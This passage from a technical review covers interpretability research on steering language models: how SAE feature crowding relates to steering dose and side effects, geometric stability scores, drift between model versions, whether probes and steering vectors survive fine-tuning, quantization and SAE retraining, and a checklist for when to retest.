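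This explanation rests on four cases, and the models differ in SAE type as well as architecture. Duan made one more controlled comparison by replacing Llama's dictionary of 32,000 features with one of 128,000. The regression still predicted side effects well, but the clean and messy groups no longer differed significantly on either measure. Both differences were in the expected direction, so the lack of significance may be due to the small groups.

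### Crowded features and smaller doses

Crowding may also make a feature easier to steer with. In *Look Before You Steer*, Khan, Channawar and colleagues (2026) measured how large a dose each feature needs to raise a model's refusal rate on 100 prompts by 10 percentage points. For each test, they chose 75 to 300 features that were more active on these kinds of prompt and had some effect on the output, then tried doses from 0.25 to 20.

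Features with close neighbours needed smaller doses. The table gives the rank correlation between the dose needed and neighbour density, which is a feature's average cosine similarity with the 50 nearest decoder directions. The table includes only features that reached the target.

| Model and layer | Correlation |
|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B, layer 20 | −0.546 |
| Gemma-2-9B, layer 36 | −0.327 |
| Gemma-2-2B, layer 20 | −0.288 |
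| Gemma-2-2B, layer 22 | −0.512 |
| Gemma-2-2B, layer 24 | −0.125 (not significant) |
| Llama 3.1 8B, layer 15 | −0.188 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, layer 23 | −0.220 |
| Qwen3-8B, layer 18 | About 0 |

In Qwen, the features that never reached the target tended to be the crowded ones, which is the opposite of the pattern elsewhere.

Khan and colleagues suggest that pushing along one feature's decoder direction also activates neighbouring features, because their directions overlap, so a smaller dose is enough when the neighbours promote the same behaviour. In Gemma-2-9B, the neighbours of easily steered features pointed more towards refusal. But a feature whose neighbours point towards refusal probably points that way itself, and this alone could explain the smaller dose.

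The correlations are useful for deciding which features to try first, but not for setting the dose, because a regression on the geometry explained almost none of the variation in dose. The measurements were also rough. On Gemma-2-2B's layer 20, nearly all the successful features needed a dose of 2, 3 or 5, and the keyword test for refusals missed 43% of them when checked against an independent judge.

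Together with Duan's GPT-2 result, these findings suggest that features that can be steered with smaller doses may have wider side effects, because crowded features need smaller doses but also disturb more of the other features. This is still a hypothesis. Khan and colleagues measured refusals in written answers at doses of up to 20 and did not measure side effects. Duan measured logits and internal features at a dose of 1. Both studies used versions of Gemma-2-2B, in which crowding only weakly predicted the number of features moved, with a correlation of 0.17.

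A crowded feature's smaller dose could also offset its larger effect on other features per unit of dose. Suppose each unit changes other features by a total of 12 for a crowded feature and 5 for an isolated one. If the crowded feature needs a dose of 3 and the isolated one needs 10, the totals are 36 and 50, so the crowded feature disturbs other features less. If the isolated feature needs a dose of only 5, its total drops to 25 and it disturbs them less. To find out which is the case, one would find the dose at which each feature produces the same change in behaviour and measure the changes to other features at that dose.

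### Geometric stability

Raju (2026), in *The Geometric Canary*, uses "stability" differently, to mean a property of how a model represents a whole set of texts. The label-based version measures whether texts with the same label lie closer together than texts with different labels. It is the rank correlation between the distances for all pairs of texts and a second list that assigns a low value to pairs with the same label and a high value to the others.

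For example, if two positive reviews are 0.2 apart, two negative reviews are 0.5 apart, and the four mixed pairs are 0.4, 0.6, 0.7 and 0.8 apart, the score is 0.62. The highest possible score for four texts is 0.83, which requires both same-label pairs to be closer than every mixed pair. Here, one mixed pair is closer than the negative pair.

The label-free version splits the coordinates of the vectors into two random halves, computes all the distances in each half, and correlates the two sets. A high score means both halves arrange the texts similarly.

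Raju compared these scores with steerability in up to 69 embedding models, which turn a text into a single vector without generating text. The label-based score had correlations of 0.89 to 0.97 with steerability on three tasks: artificial sentences with positive or negative sentiment, real film reviews, and judging whether one sentence follows from another. Separability alone did almost as well in most cases, but the label-based score still had correlations of 0.62 to 0.76 after controlling for two standard measures of separability. The label-free score had a correlation of 0.77 on the artificial sentences but only about 0.10 on the film reviews, and it was not significant on the film reviews or the third task. A model can arrange texts consistently by topic or length without separating them by sentiment.

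The main weakness is what "steering" means in these experiments. Raju trained a probe on the embeddings, moved the embeddings along the probe's own weight vector w, and recorded how far the same probe's accuracy fell. The probe's score for an embedding e is w · e + b, so moving e by α in the direction of w gives

new score = old score + α‖w‖

The push raises every text's probe score by the same amount. Once it is large enough, the probe gives every text the same label, and its accuracy on two equally common classes is 50%. A probe that starts at 95% can lose 45 percentage points, while one that starts at 70% can lose only 20, so models that separate the classes well will look more steerable almost by definition. Later layers never process the change, and it doesn't affect the text that any model writes.

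The partial correlations don't remove this problem. They show that the label-based score contains information that the two separability measures don't, but the score itself measures how well the labels are separated. Raju calculates it from a single set of distances, without disturbing the model or the data, so it is weak evidence that stability matters in its own right. The signal-to-noise ratio has better support for choosing a steering direction, since Bhattarai and Alhanai tested it against language model outputs.

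### Drift between model versions

Raju also measured how much further training changes a model's internal geometry. Drift is defined as 1 minus the rank correlation between the pairwise distances before and after the change. Across 22 pairs of a base model and its instruction-tuned version, drift in the last layer averaged about 26%, ranging from 10% in a BLOOM model to 42% in a SmolLM model. Quantization, which stores the weights with fewer bits to save memory, caused a drift of about 6% or less.

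High drift is a good reason to retest a handle, but low drift does not show that it still works. If training rotated all the activations together, the distances between them would stay the same and the drift would be zero, but an old steering vector would point in the wrong direction. The study's 23rd pair is two Pythia models trained separately on slightly different data, so neither is an instruction-tuned version of the other. Their drift was 10.6%, lower than for all but one of the real pairs, yet there is no general reason to expect a direction from one training run to work in another.

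### Directions after fine-tuning

A more direct test is to apply a direction from the old model to the new one. Duan (2026), in *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, did this with probes, which read properties from a model's activations. Duan trained probes on Gemma-2-2B and Qwen2.5-7B for four properties, such as whether a prompt contains personal data, then applied them unchanged to updated versions of the same models. Duan scored the probes by AUC, the chance that a probe ranks a random positive example above a random negative one.

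| Update | Cases in which AUC fell by at least 0.05 |
|---|---|
| Quantization (three kinds) | 0.8% to 3.3% |
| Fine-tuning with LoRA | 43% |
| Fine-tuning a quantized model (QLoRA) | 54% |

How often such a drop occurred also depended on the property being probed. It occurred in 57% of cases for probes that detect personal data, but in only 8% for probes that tell harmless prompts from similar but unsafe ones. *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models* (2026) found the same contrast between fine-tuning and quantization. In Qwen2.5-7B, fine-tuning on just 256 examples lowered the performance of ordinary probes by 8.1 points.

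Fine-tuning usually moved the information rather than erasing it. New probes that Duan trained on the updated models typically recovered 98% of the lost performance. Duan also found a way to keep the old probe, which was to run the same unlabelled prompts through both versions of the model, fit a map from the new activations to the old ones, and apply the probe to the mapped activations. This repaired all 111 cases that needed it. Duan did not try the equivalent for steering, which would need a map in the other direction. If the steering vector is a difference in means, it is easier to recompute it by running the original examples through the new model.

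Steering vectors also partly transfer between versions of a model. In *Small Vectors, Big Effects*, vectors trained to improve mathematical reasoning in an instruction-tuned or mathematical version gave the base version between 28% and 74% of the improvement it got from its own vectors.

A quick check is to compute the cosine between the old vector and the new one. *On the Generalization of Steering Vectors for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness* (2026) points out that two random directions in 2,560 dimensions typically have a cosine within about 0.02 of zero. A cosine of 0.1 is therefore clearly more than chance, but it means only a tenth of the old vector's length lies along the new direction.

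Some people write a direction into the model's weights instead of adding it at every run. In *Does Fine-Tuning Undo Activation Steering?*, Glass, Tucker and colleagues (2026) did this to make five models answer more briefly, then trained the edited models further. The table gives the average answer length in tokens.

| Model | Original | After the edit | After supervised fine-tuning | After reinforcement learning |
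|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 82 | 53 | 53 | 55 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 170 | 85 | 70 | 77 |
| Llama 3 8B | 130 | 76 | 64 | 75 |
| Qwen3-14B | 31 | 17 | 27 | 15 |
| SOLAR 10.7B | 127 | 72 | 128 | 75 |

Reinforcement learning preserved the effect in every model. Supervised fine-tuning preserved it in the three Llama models but removed most of it in Qwen and all of it in SOLAR. For reinforcement learning, Glass and colleagues checked that unedited models still gave much longer answers than edited ones after the same training. They don't report this check for supervised fine-tuning, so that training may itself have helped keep the Llama models' answers short.

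Across all the experiments, the later training reversed less than 1% of the edit's change to the weights, even where the old behaviour had returned. The models had learned another way to produce it, much like the redundant features in the French example. Checking that an edit is still in the weights is therefore not enough to show that its effect has lasted. Whether the effect lasts seems to depend on how much the new training data conflict with it. A second edit, which changed how often the models refused requests, lost 69% of its effect in supervised fine-tuning, where about 0.1% of the examples were refusals.

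### SAE features after retraining

SAE features can also be unstable because training a second SAE on the same model can produce a different set of features. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained SAEs that differed only in their random starting weights. Only 30% of the features in a 131,000-feature SAE for Llama 3 8B also appeared in the others.

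Retraining an SAE doesn't change the language model, so adding a feature's saved decoder direction still has exactly the same effect. Looking the feature up by its number no longer works, because feature 4,012 in the new dictionary may have nothing to do with feature 4,012 in the old one. It is therefore safer to save the vector itself, along with the layer and the steering strength.

A feature that fails to reappear isn't necessarily noise. In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) found that such features have little effect individually but lie in subspaces that do reappear. For example, two SAEs may learn features that span the same plane but point in different directions within it. So a direction built from several related features may be easier to reproduce than any one of them.

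Training can also make dictionaries more repeatable. In *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization*, Jedryszek and Crook (2026) added a penalty on large weights when training SAEs for Pythia-70M. The share of features whose encoder and decoder vectors both matched across three training runs rose from under 2% to about 35%. Steering success rose from 6.3% to 13.0%, but the 13.0% figure leaves out 115 of the 300 sampled features because they had no valid description. If all of those had failed, the success rate would have been 8%. The penalty also eliminated about 90% of the dictionary, so the benefit may come mostly from having fewer features.

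An old SAE may remain usable after the language model changes. *DLM-Scope* (2026) inserted SAEs trained on a base diffusion model, Dream-7B, into its instruction-tuned version, where they worked almost as well as SAEs trained on that version, except at the deepest layer. *SAE as a Crystal Ball* (2026) found that fine-tuning Qwen2.5-7B on mathematics mainly affected a small subset of features. Neither result shows that a particular feature still steers the same way, but both suggest testing the old features before training a new SAE.

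### When to retest

How much to repeat depends on what has changed.

| Change | What to repeat |
|---|---|
| Any fine-tuning, including small LoRA updates | Compute the direction again, then repeat the dose sweep and the tests of stability and collateral |
| Quantization | Run a short check at the chosen dose |
| Further training of a model with an edit in its weights | Test the behaviour itself, even if the edit is intact |
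| A new SAE for the same model | Nothing if the old vector is saved; otherwise find and test a feature from scratch |
| A new kind of prompt, such as another language or much longer texts | Measure stability on the new prompts |
| A higher dose | Measure collateral and check the written text |

The short check after quantization is worthwhile because the evidence that quantization is mostly harmless comes from probes, not steering. Glass and colleagues also warn that quantization might weaken an edit to the weights, since other researchers have found that it can restore knowledge a model was trained to forget.

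These checks are easier with a fixed set of about 100 prompts and saved results for no steering, the handle, and a random vector of the same length. With a set of this size, a success rate of 80% could fall by up to about 11 points by chance if the two tests are independent. Using the same prompts each time usually makes the comparison more precise, and reading the answers that changed often shows whether the handle has weakened or started to do something else.
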